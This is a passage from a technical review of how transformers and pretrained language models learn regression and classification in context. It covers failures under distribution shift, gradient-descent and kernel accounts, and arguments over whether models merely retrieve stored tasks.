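The kernel methods hardly decline in relative terms as the coefficients grow, although Naim and colleagues describe a smooth decline and contrast it with the transformer's "cliff-shaped collapse". The kernel methods' predictions are linear in the labels, so multiplying the coefficients by 10 multiplies their squared error by about 100, which leaves it the same relative to the average squared label. The same change multiplies the transformer's error by about three million. Relative to the average squared label, the transformer's error is 0.00002 at σ = 1, 0.02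 at 2, 0.15 at 3, 0.37 at 5 and 0.65 at 10. Much of the collapse's abruptness therefore comes from the tiny error at σ = 1, but the model does lose most of its advantage over always predicting zero.

A second test isolates the labels. Naim and colleagues took prompts from the training distribution, multiplied all the labels by α, and calculated

r(α) = (average size of the new predictions) / (α × average size of the original predictions).

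If the average size of the predictions rises from 0.5 to 2 when the labels grow tenfold, r is 0.4. For least squares, r is always 1. The transformer's r fell well below 1 as α increased, so its predictions grew more slowly than the labels. This is stronger evidence against an exact regression algorithm than a failure on large inputs, because the inputs had not changed and r is 1 for every linear smoother.

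A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed on inputs between −1 and 0, which have the same magnitudes, so large numbers are not the only difficulty. Another experiment used 10 input dimensions and random two-layer networks without constant terms as the target functions. Multiplying the labels by 10 raised the normalised error from 0.23 to 0.79, while multiplying the inputs by only 3 raised it to 0.77. Tripling the inputs to such networks also triples the labels, so here too the change in the inputs causes most of the increase in error.

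### Two proposed bottlenecks

Naim and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the architecture. In a standard transformer, a final normalisation step rescales the last vector before the network converts it into a prediction. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier γ and offset β to each entry. The normalised vector has a length of at most √m, where m is its number of entries, so after the last step its length is at most

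max|γ| · √m + |β|.

A linear read-out of a vector with bounded length is itself bounded, so the magnitude of the model's output cannot exceed some value B on any prompt. This explains the boundary values that Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had observed. It also proves that such a model cannot be distribution-independent over all real inputs, because the magnitude of every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds B.

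The bound does not explain the errors in the table, though. Removing the normalisation from a trained model raised the error at σ = 1 to 434, which is unsurprising because the read-out had been trained on normalised vectors. A model trained without normalisation from the start was accurate at σ = 1 but deteriorated as before, and its ratio r(α) also fell well below 1.

The second proposed bottleneck is attention. If the highest of n scores exceeds all the others by at least Δ, the position with that score receives a softmax weight of at least

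1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

If one of 40 positions has an attention score at least 5 higher than every other, softmax gives it a weight of at least 0.79. Naim and colleagues measured how many positions effectively contribute by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights on 40 positions give 40, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two positions give about 1.7. As they drew the query from a wider range, the first-layer average fell to about 1.8 at σ = 9, so the query could draw on only a small part of the prompt.

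This measurement varied the query, whereas the main experiment varied the coefficients, so it does not show that concentrated attention caused the errors in the table. Neither flattening the attention weights in a trained model nor training with a flatter softmax helped, which suggests that the failure doesn't require concentrated attention. The next table compares some other variants on the same straight-line task.

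| Variant | σ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| No final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Set-based network | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Training range −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| Built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

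The set-based network has neither attention nor a final normalisation step, yet it deteriorates even more, so it is hard to attribute the whole failure to either component. A simpler explanation is that all these networks are flexible functions trained only on small coefficients. The model in the last row supports this explanation. It uses a transformer to compute features from the inputs alone and an explicit ridge formula to fit the labels. Its predictions are therefore linear in the labels, and its error grows only about as fast as the squared labels.

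Training on a wider range of values delayed the rise in error but did not prevent it. A model trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 stayed accurate up to σ = 5 and then deteriorated. Training on values between −100 and 100 with the same procedure gave errors above 2,000 even at σ = 1. Values in that range can produce targets as large as 10,100, so these errors reflect the difficulty of optimisation more than how the model extrapolates.

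### What a failed shift rules out

The failures refute the strong claim that these transformers have learned a least-squares procedure that works for any numbers. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a transformer computes a regression solution within some range. The output bound applies to every network with a final normalisation step, including one that solves regression perfectly for all labels below the bound, so failing on labels above it does not distinguish such a network from one that retrieves stored tasks. Ordinary least-squares software also has a limited range, though a vastly wider one, since it fails when its numbers exceed the largest value the computer can store.

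Naim and colleagues answer that the failures begin well before any hard limit, and that a regression algorithm should become inaccurate only when the problem is ill-conditioned or the function lies outside the assumed class. That is true of an exact solver, but larger inputs can make gradient descent with a learned, fixed step size diverge suddenly. Such divergence cannot explain the failures on the label-scaling test, because gradient descent from zero passes that test at any step size. The transformers' computation must therefore depend non-linearly on the labels, with an effect that is small within the training range and large beyond it.

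Evidence also suggests that the learned procedure works outside its training tasks when the inputs stay familiar. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and two-layer networks in 20 dimensions, and tested each model on all three classes. Given enough examples, a model tested on a class it wasn't trained on had roughly the same error as a function from its training class fitted to those examples by gradient descent. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions treated quadratic data much as linear regression would. On unfamiliar classes, the models trained on linear and quadratic functions also had an error peak at 20 examples, the double descent pattern described earlier for noisy labels.

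Wang and colleagues treat this as a limitation, because the models did not learn the new class of function. But the result is also evidence that the models run a form of regression. No linear function could have produced those labels, so the models could not have retrieved a matching task from training, yet their errors still followed those of a linear fit.

### When wider training data helps

If the limits come largely from the training distribution, a suitable change to that distribution should move them. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove when this happens for a single layer of linear attention. They first draw the training weights from a normal distribution on one r-dimensional subspace and the test weights from a subspace at an angle θ to it. As the prompts grow longer, the expected squared error approaches

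r sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance. At 90 degrees and without noise, the error is r, the same as always predicting zero.

The formula holds because, for standard normal inputs, Γ approaches a projection onto the training subspace during training, so the layer uses only the part of w in that subspace. If all training tasks point along (1, 0) and the test task is (cos θ, sin θ), the layer recovers (cos θ, 0), and its squared error is sin²θ.

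Suppose that half of the training tasks lie along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1). Γ has to keep both directions, so the layer also recovers any mixture of them, even though no training task mixes them. Kwon and colleagues prove this for two or more perpendicular subspaces, with an error that approaches σ² at every angle. For two 5-dimensional subspaces without noise, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.5, a tenth of the zero predictor's, if there are more than 99 examples in training and at least as many in the test.

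They observed the same contrast in a 6-layer GPT-2-style transformer with d = 20. When training used one subspace, the model's error depended on the angle even with far more than the 20 noiseless examples needed to determine w, so a lack of information cannot explain the failure. When training used two subspaces, the error fell nearly to zero at all angles between them. This result helps explain the failures that Hill and colleagues found with restricted weights, since their training tasks had no component in the directions of the test tasks.

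A deep transformer may fail to generalize to new tasks even when its training tasks span every dimension. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks whose weight vectors had length 1 in 10 dimensions and lay within an angle φ of a fixed vector. These vectors form a cap of the sphere, and even a narrow cap spans all 10 dimensions. When φ was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on tasks inside or near the cap. Above that angle, they did about equally well on the whole sphere. With noise of variance 0.25, the transition moved to about 135 degrees.

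A 120-degree cap contains about 94% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, so the model has trained on nearly every region. The generalisation is still substantial, because the task opposite the cap's centre is 60 degrees from the nearest training task. Using that training task's vector to predict would give a squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues note that for tasks outside the cap, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap can at best choose the closest vector in it, so the transformers outperform that predictor there. The transition stayed near 120 degrees in 3 dimensions, where the cap contains only 75% of the sphere, and in networks with 2, 3 or 10 layers. Sphere coverage and network depth therefore don't seem to determine where the transition occurs.

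Specialised models, trained on narrow caps, did beat least squares on short prompts from the same cap, because they had learned which tasks were likely. Above the transition, models performed much like least squares, except that their error did not reach zero after 10 examples.

The number of tasks matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on 4 to 2,048 tasks from a spherical cap, and varied the cap's width. Models trained on few tasks learned only those tasks. Models trained on more tasks from a narrow cap could also handle new tasks from that cap, but only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap predicted well on the opposite side of the sphere.

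Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill and colleagues saw no such generalisation because perpendicular tasks have an inner product of zero. This fits the result of Kwon and colleagues. A task opposite a training task is as far from it as possible on the sphere but lies on the same line, whereas a perpendicular task lies in a direction that the training data never used. Goddard and colleagues also propose that the failures reported by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz occurred because the training inputs were too uniform. When they varied the diversity of the inputs, they found a noisy transition towards better generalisation.

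## Running the same tests on pretrained language models

Language models such as GPT-4 were trained to predict the next piece of text, not specifically to solve regression problems from examples. They can still be given such problems in writing, and their answers can be compared with the usual baselines. But researchers lose several of the controls that made linear regression a convenient test case, and have to find substitutes.

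### What changes when the learner was trained on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. A number such as −1.37 can take several tokens, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. Experimenters often round numbers to keep prompts short. Rounding adds an error that no method can remove, so the baselines should receive the same rounded numbers. Always taking the most probable token gives roughly the model's most probable answer, but the mean of the model's distribution over answers minimises expected squared error. Averaging many sampled answers brings the output closer to that mean.

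The optimal predictor for the model's own training distribution is also unknown. An experimenter can choose a distribution of test functions and calculate the best predictor for it, but the training text did not follow that distribution. If the model does worse than this predictor, it may be poor at learning from the examples, or its training may simply have favoured other functions. Describing the distribution in the prompt, or comparing the model with the best predictors for several distributions, helps to separate these two explanations.

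A pretrained model's training text may contain the test, since benchmark datasets and the formulas behind them are often public. Drawing new functions at random prevents the model from recalling stored answers. For a public dataset, the experimenter can measure how much the model already knows by asking for the answer without giving any examples.

A language model may write out a calculation before it answers, or run code if it has tools. A model that calls a least-squares routine will answer perfectly, but this is no evidence that its layers carry out regression. To test the layers, the experimenter has to switch off tools and written reasoning and allow only enough tokens for the answer. Telling the model to output only a number is a weaker control, because some models reason in hidden text first.

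### Regression with written numbers

*From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both among the leading models of early 2024. Each prompt began with an instruction to output only the number, then listed 50 examples as lines of text, followed by a query. The inputs were drawn from a standard normal distribution and rounded to two decimals, and the weights were drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The table gives mean absolute errors over 100 random seeds for a linear task in which only one of three inputs affected the label.

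| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 5.32 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| Linear regression | 0.12 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of about 40. Linear regression would recover the weights exactly from noiseless data, so its error of 0.12 probably comes from rounding to two decimals. This rounding moves an input by 0.0025 on average, and multiplying by the average weight of 50 gives 0.125. Claude 3 was therefore close to the best possible result on the rounded data.

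Claude 3 came third out of 31 methods on this task, ahead of ridge regression and the Lasso, but the ranking is less impressive than the model's error. Vacareanu and colleagues left every method at the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library. The default penalty of 1 would by itself give ridge regression and the Lasso an error of about 0.8 here. Random forests and gradient boosting approximate a straight line by a series of steps, so they are not hard to beat on a linear function.

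These figures also allow a version of the label-range test described earlier. With 50 examples, the correct answer lies outside the range of the labels in 2 out of 51 prompts on average. These prompts alone give any weighted average of the labels an expected error of at least 0.77, more than five times Claude 3's error. But only about four of the 100 queries would have had such answers, so a lucky draw could have made the test much easier. A larger set of prompts chosen to have answers outside the range would settle whether Claude 3 is doing more than averaging labels.

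For non-linear regression, the same study used three benchmark functions from 1991. A language model could have seen data from these formulas in training, so the experimenters also invented five new functions. One of them was

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100),

with x between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten most accurate methods on this function were language models, and Claude 3 Opus came first. The new formula makes contamination unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a neighbour rule. With 50 examples spread over this range, the nearest one is typically about 1 unit from the query, so interpolating between neighbours would work well. The language models struggled with functions generated by random neural networks, though they generally still beat simple rules such as averaging all the labels.

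When models did explain their predictions, the explanation sometimes did not match the predicted number, so these explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### Functions drawn from a known distribution

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, restored an optimal reference by drawing the test functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. If the kernel and the noise variance σ² are known, the optimal prediction is

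ŷ = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where K contains the kernel values between pairs of examples and k* those between each example and the query. This is kernel ridge regression with a penalty of σ².

In one study, researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on functions of one to four inputs, with up to 49 examples. For each number of inputs, they drew 200 functions from four kernels that differed in the smoothness of the functions they produced. The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and stayed well below the expected error of copying the label of the nearest example. The two larger models did better than the smallest, with no significant difference between them.

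Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply recall earlier values from the prompt. The nearest-neighbour comparison gives little support for this, because a model that always predicted zero would do at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. The noise variance and the variance of the functions were both 0.001, so always predicting zero has an expected absolute error of 0.036. Copying the nearest label has the same expected error if its input coincides with the query, because the copied label and the correct label contain separate noise. If the nearest input is far away, the error rises to about 0.050. Even predicting the function's exact value would give an error of 0.025.

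Matching Gaussian-process regression is better evidence, but only when the examples are informative. In four dimensions, the nearest of 49 examples is typically about 7 units from the query. For the two kernels with the shorter length scale, function values at points that far apart are almost unrelated, so the optimal prediction is close to zero. Low errors in four dimensions may therefore show only that the model predicted values near zero.

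For the same short-scale kernels, the models sometimes had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression. No method can do this on average if the regression uses the correct kernel and noise variance, so either the lower errors were due to chance or the regression was not quite optimal. Including the zero predictor as a baseline and measuring the SPD between the model and the optimal predictor would make these results easier to interpret.

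The study also tested which kernel best described the models' inductive biases by calculating how probable their predictions were under different Gaussian processes. With one input, the roughest kernel gave the highest probabilities. But predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel also scored higher under the roughest one, because rough kernels spread probability over a wider range of values. The ranking therefore does not establish that the models are biased towards rough functions. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions moved its errors closer to those of the optimal predictor, which suggests further training can change these biases.

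### Boolean functions and nearest neighbours

Boolean inputs avoid most number-formatting problems because the model only has to read and write 0s and 1s. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B a short instruction followed by labelled strings of bits. All three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule on conjunctions and majority functions with up to 7 bits. GPT-4 did slightly better than the rule with 15 bits, but this lead is uncertain because each accuracy came from only 100 functions, which gives an accuracy of 80% a standard error of 4 percentage points.

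To argue against memorisation, they note that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits. But the relevant class, conjunctions, has only 3⁷, or 2,187, members, because each bit must be 1, must be 0 or does not matter. The model is unlikely to have seen a particular prompt, but its training text certainly contained rules built from "and" and "not". Random tasks are therefore stronger evidence against recall of specific answers than against recognition of a familiar kind of rule.

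In a second experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not present the examples as text. They kept the weights of GPT-2 fixed and trained only new input and output layers around it. This model beat the nearest-neighbour rule on conjunctions but fell well short of the near-perfect accuracy of a fully trained transformer. They then gave it prompts in which the first 20 labels were random and the next 80 followed the nearest-neighbour rule. GPT-2 predicted those 80 almost perfectly, and some of its attention heads focused on the label of the nearest earlier input. A network with random fixed weights, trained in the same way, barely exceeded chance. Training on text had therefore produced attention patterns that the new layers could use for a neighbour rule, but the experiment does not show that GPT-2 uses them this way on ordinary text.

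### Classification tests from 2026

In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) describe a direct test of whether a pretrained model behaves like gradient descent on linear regression. They planned to compare the squared error of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with the errors of one gradient step from zero and of GD++, and to test TinyLlama on sine waves. The paper gives no results for TinyLlama, so the experiment does not yet provide evidence for or against the gradient-descent account.

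GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model were tested on a classification task. Each input is yμ + z, where the label y is +1 or −1, μ is a random vector of length R that defines the task, and z is standard normal noise. Each prompt gives the inputs as text, with every number written to four decimal places, so a prompt with 40 examples and a query in 200 dimensions contains 8,200 of these numbers.

When R was 6.45, the averaging estimator, Xᵀy/k, would classify over 99.9% of queries correctly with only 5 examples in 200 dimensions. Gemini's accuracy was well below this in many settings. When R was 0.3, even a method given μ could classify only 62% of queries correctly, and the averaging estimator would reach about 53% with 40 examples in 50 dimensions, so poor results there are very weak evidence about the model. The high-signal results suggest that these models do not reliably perform even a simple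 average over long lists of written numbers, although difficulty reading the numbers could also explain the low accuracy.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared predictions on text instead of numbers. For each query in six datasets, they gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B the most similar training examples. They then measured how often the models chose the same label as a nearest-neighbour rule or a logistic regression given the same examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With 10 examples, GPT-4o-mini's kappa with the neighbour rule ranged from 0.87 on a set of news articles to 0.09 on a dataset for detecting machine-written text.

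On average, the language models agreed slightly more with the neighbour rule than with logistic regression, which Narnoli and Surdeanu take as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbours than gradient descent. This is hard to infer from their design because every example in the prompt counted as a neighbour, so the unweighted rule returned the most common label. When that label is correct for the query, a model that classifies the query correctly without using the examples will also agree with the rule.

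Agreement was higher on datasets where the examples were more relevant to the query, with a correlation of 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini with 10 examples. With only six datasets, a correlation of this size could plausibly arise by chance. On movie-review sentiment, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time with either one example or 30, while the neighbour rule's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The model's accuracy on this task comes more from its training than from the examples.

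### The case for implicit gradient descent

Accuracy and agreement leave the mechanism open. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that language models fine-tune themselves implicitly as they read the examples. Their argument starts from a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Its weight matrix becomes W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is the error signal for that input, so its output for a new input x is

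W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The sum has the same form as linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, from attention to a weight change. Without the softmax, attending to the examples in a prompt adds a sum of this form to the layer's output without them, which is equivalent to changing the layer's weights.

So far this is only an analogy. Content vectors take the place of error signals, but nothing in the derivation makes them measure an error. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, also object that the analogy leaves the loss function and the training data unspecified. They supply both and keep the softmax. Let vᵢ and aᵢ be the content and address vectors at position i, and let φ be a feature map for which φ(a)·φ(b) = exp(a·b).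 One gradient step on a model f(x) = Wφ(x) with the loss

−(1/ηD) Σ vᵢ·Wφ(aᵢ)

adds (1/D) Σ vᵢφ(aᵢ)ᵀ to W. Applied to the request vector from the query, this gives exactly the softmax average if D is the sum of the exponentials.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any softmax attention layer, even one with random weights. The loss is also linear in W, so its gradient does not depend on the model's current predictions, and a gradient step cannot correct errors as it would in regression. The equivalence is therefore no evidence that training on text teaches a model to solve regression problems by gradient descent.

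Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. Both methods used the same examples, up to 32 per task. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value projection matrices and made a single pass through the examples in prompt order.

To compare predictions, they counted the queries that fine-tuning got right and the original model got wrong. In-context learning got 86% of these right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. Part of this overlap comes from the high accuracy of in-context learning, which averaged about 76% over all queries in both models. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model's overlap was 92% and its overall accuracy was 93%, so general accuracy alone could explain the overlap there.

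The internal comparison used the change each method made to the attention layers' output, relative to a prompt without examples. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes.

### Objections from internals and predictions

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in this last measurement. Dai and colleagues had scaled the output vectors to length 1 before calculating the changes, so the original vector did not cancel out. Suppose two methods add unrelated random vectors to the original output, each with three times the original's squared length. The measure then gives a similarity of 0.25, higher than either reported average. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

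They also compared the model with an untrained version of itself, which cannot learn in context. The table gives the cosine similarity between the changes that in-context examples caused and those that fine-tuning caused, first in the attention outputs and then in the attention scores.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Scores, trained | Scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
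| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For the outputs, the untrained model scored about as high as the trained one, so this similarity cannot come from an ability learned in training. The scores are more mixed. The trained model has a large advantage on SST5 and a smaller one on Subj.

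Deutch and colleagues point out another difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning also uses gradients from later ones. They tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity of the outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of the scores from 0.27 to 0.34. The results count against the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the language model itself. They do not show whether the layers fit a much smaller model by gradient descent, as in the linear self-attention construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

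Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, mainly tested the model's predictions. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when they reordered the 8 examples in a prompt. This alone does not refute the version proposed by Dai and colleagues, because their single-pass fine-tuning also depends on order. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested two order-dependent optimizers, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order. Least squares, ridge regression and kernel smoothers ignore order too, so the LLaMA-7B result counts equally against them as models of in-context learning.

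They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists in-context learning produced from the same examples in two different orders. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over at most 8 examples. Its accuracy on a news dataset was poor, at 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512. The experiment shows that long fine-tuning on a few examples is a bad model of in-context learning, but a single small step might behave differently.

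An argument based on the weights is less convincing. Shen and colleagues calculate that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would require over 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's matrices to be zero, which is far from true. However, rotating the coordinates of the internal vectors makes sparse matrices dense without changing what an attention layer computes, so the lack of zeros rules out that particular set of weights but not the algorithm.

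### Kernel regression over internal vectors

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that language models act as kernel smoothers that compare the internal representations of the examples and the query, so similarity can depend on meaning. They model the training text as the output of a random process that switches between hidden states, with different starting states for different tasks. Under this assumption, they prove that the Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel average as the number of examples grows, up to an error that depends on how much the task differs from the training text as a whole.

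The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and the researchers call its link to attention a "loose analogy". They tested the link inside GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on movie-review sentiment. For each attention head, they averaged the example labels, weighted by the head's attention to each example, and compared the result with the model's own prediction. In some heads between layers 16 and 21, the two agreed on up to 89.2% of queries.

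The attention weights come from the network, so this is evidence about its internals, but it is only a correlation. By layer 16, the model may already represent the query as a positive review, and a head could attend to positive examples because of that. The weighted average would then match the prediction even if the model did not use it. The 89.2% is also the best result from many heads, on a task with only two possible labels.

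Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, or why they often still perform well when the labels in the prompt are random. A kernel average of random labels would give random predictions, so in those cases the model must be relying on something else, such as what it learned about sentiment in training. One could test whether the model uses the average at all by replacing the output of the best-matching heads with an average of altered labels and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

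## What near-optimal regression shows about lookup accounts

The regression experiments supply an argument against lookup accounts, which explain a model's success by the retrieval of stored or nearby cases:

1. If the model worked by a given kind of lookup, its error on a certain test would be at least b.
2. The model's error on that test is far below b.
3. Therefore the model does not work by that kind of lookup on that test.

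Measurement settles the second premise, so nearly all the dispute is about the first. The bound b has to hold for every version of the lookup account, because the argument doesn't rule out any version that the calculation omits. The conclusion also applies to only one trained model at a time, and transformers trained on a few dozen tasks do behave as if they recall those tasks.

### How strong each refutation is

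The least plausible lookup account is that the model recalls whole training prompts. If we compare the 800 input numbers of each 40-example prompt position by position, the closest of 32 million training prompts is typically about 35 away from a test prompt. A prompt of all zeros would be closer, at about 28. The model would therefore have nothing useful to retrieve, at least if similarity means closeness in the ordinary sense.

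A model that recalled tasks by picking the best single weight vector from training would have an error of at least 0.216, but the measured error is 0.0006. The model of Garg and colleagues also has only 9.5 million weights, so it could accurately store only a small fraction of the 32 million training vectors, which contain 640 million numbers. The 0.216 bound does not cover blends of many stored vectors, and Raventós and colleagues tested only two such blends, dMMSE and a smoothed variant. The evidence against recall is very strong for a single stored vector and good, but not conclusive, for blends in general.

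The argument against averaging nearby labels is the most general of the three, because the label-range bound (0.015 with 40 examples, 25 times the model's error) holds even if the network learned its measure of similarity in training. The bound does not apply to rules with negative weights, but least squares is itself such a rule.

### Retrieving a procedure instead of an answer

A defender of lookup can accept all this and revise the claim about what the model retrieves. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), François Chollet compares a language model to "a continuous, interpolative kind of database" that holds programs as well as facts. In this comparison, part of a prompt selects a program and the rest is its input. Because the database is continuous, a prompt can also select a point between stored programs. Chollet offers this as one mental model among several.

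Under a lookup account of regression, the transformer uses the examples to find a stored program for linear regression, then runs it on the prompt. A single set of weights can hold such a program, since *Transformers as Statisticians* proves that a transformer can carry out ridge regression to any chosen precision. Experiments on mixed training data give the account some support. The model that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on dense and sparse functions seemed to interpolate between two procedures, although another of their models could not combine straight lines with waves.

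It is plausible that the model retrieves a stored regression program, but this version of the lookup account gives up most of the original claim. Unlike a stored answer, which is useful for only one task, a regression program computes a new weight vector for every prompt. The model would therefore be computing solutions to tasks it never saw, at least for prompts like those it was trained on. The only part of the retrieval claim left is that the program came from training, which nobody disputes.

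Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, makes the stronger claim that language models perform "a form of universal approximate retrieval", rebuilding likely completions word by word without principled reasoning. When his group tested this on planning problems, GPT-4 reached 30% accuracy in Blocks World, where a plan has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its performance fell steeply when they changed the names of the actions and objects, although standard planning software has no trouble with renamed problems.

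The renaming test is good because retrieval and planning imply different results, but a computation learned from narrow data could fail it too. For the regression model of Garg and colleagues, reordering the 20 input coordinates is a kind of renaming, and it leaves the average error unchanged because every ordering was equally likely in training. But the transformers of Hill and colleagues failed along input directions missing from training. GPT-4's failure therefore shows that its planning depended on familiar names, which is compatible with retrieval but doesn't establish it.

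Kambhampati's treatment of fine-tuning is harder to defend. If further training on solved problems improved a model's plans, he argues, this would only be "converting the planning task into a memory-based approximate retrieval". On that reading, both failure and success after training are evidence of retrieval, with success showing only that retrieval has improved, so no score could count against the account. A defender could repair it by predicting which problems the model would still get wrong with the enlarged memory, as the figure of 0.216 is a prediction for recall of single tasks.

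He acknowledges that memorising is hard to tell from solving, in people as well as machines. His example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which became much less informative once candidates had practised it. Randomly drawn regression tasks avoid this problem because each test uses a new weight vector that no one could have practised on.

### Similarity in a learned space

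Another way to defend lookup is to keep the idea of similarity but measure it in a space that training creates. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives this idea a mathematical form. He proves that gradient descent with very small steps produces a model

y(x) = b(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(x′) dt.

The sum runs over the training examples, and b is the model before training. The gradient ∇y(x) shows how the prediction for x changes with each of the network's weights, and the integral is taken along the path of those weights during training. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights move both predictions in the same direction. The coefficient aᵢ measures how sensitive the loss was to the prediction for example i during training. Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent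 to a method that "simply memorizes the data", and that their weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples".

For an in-context learner, each training example in this formula is a whole training prompt, including its query. The theorem therefore suggests a form of prompt recall. The distances above do not refute it, because prompts that are far apart in the ordinary sense can be close under this kernel. In Domingos's example, the maxima of a sine wave are far apart on the axis but close in gradient space.

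However, the kernel form excludes very little. Least squares has it too. In the worked prompt, the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the labels are 2 and 1, and the query is (0, 1). Solving Gα = y, where G contains the inner products between the examples, gives α = (3, −1). The prediction is then

3(x₁·x_query) − (x₂·x_query) = 3·0 − 1 = −1,

which is the exact least-squares answer. Anyone who infers from the kernel form that a network merely memorises would have to draw the same conclusion about least squares.

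A model with this form can also be accurate far from its training data. Suppose we train the model y = wx, starting from w = 0, on the single example x = 1, y = 2. The gradient with respect to w is x, so K(x, 1) is proportional to x, and the fully trained model predicts 2x. If the true function is y = 2x, the model is exactly right even at x = 1,000. Domingos expects deep networks to lose accuracy away from their training examples, as kernel methods often do in high dimensions, and transformers' failures under distribution shift fit this expectation. But whether accuracy falls depends on the kernel, and the theorem does not determine which kernel a transformer acquires.

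In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found that their networks solved the task perfectly in simple cases. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the network failed on inputs too different from its training data, which they regard as support for Domingos. They also find the coefficients aᵢ hard to interpret because they depend on the query. Domingos points out that in an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are fixed after training.

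Neither the original proof nor its extension by Courtois and colleagues covers Adam, the optimizer Garg and colleagues used to train their regression models. The extension allows steps of finite size, with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. Domingos thinks a similar result probably holds for other variants of gradient descent but leaves the proof open. If it does hold, it applies equally to a transformer that recalls 32 training tasks and to one that matches ridge regression after training on 32,768, so it cannot explain why they behave differently.

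A kernel account can be tested once it specifies the kernel and the cases being compared. The kernel methods that Naim and colleagues tested do not describe their transformer's behaviour outside its training range, but neither does least squares.

### A map fitted to one distribution

A more modest deflationary view fits the evidence better. Training on millions of tasks from one distribution may produce a function that matches the optimal estimator on that distribution but not elsewhere. Tests on prompts from that distribution could not distinguish such a function from a general procedure.

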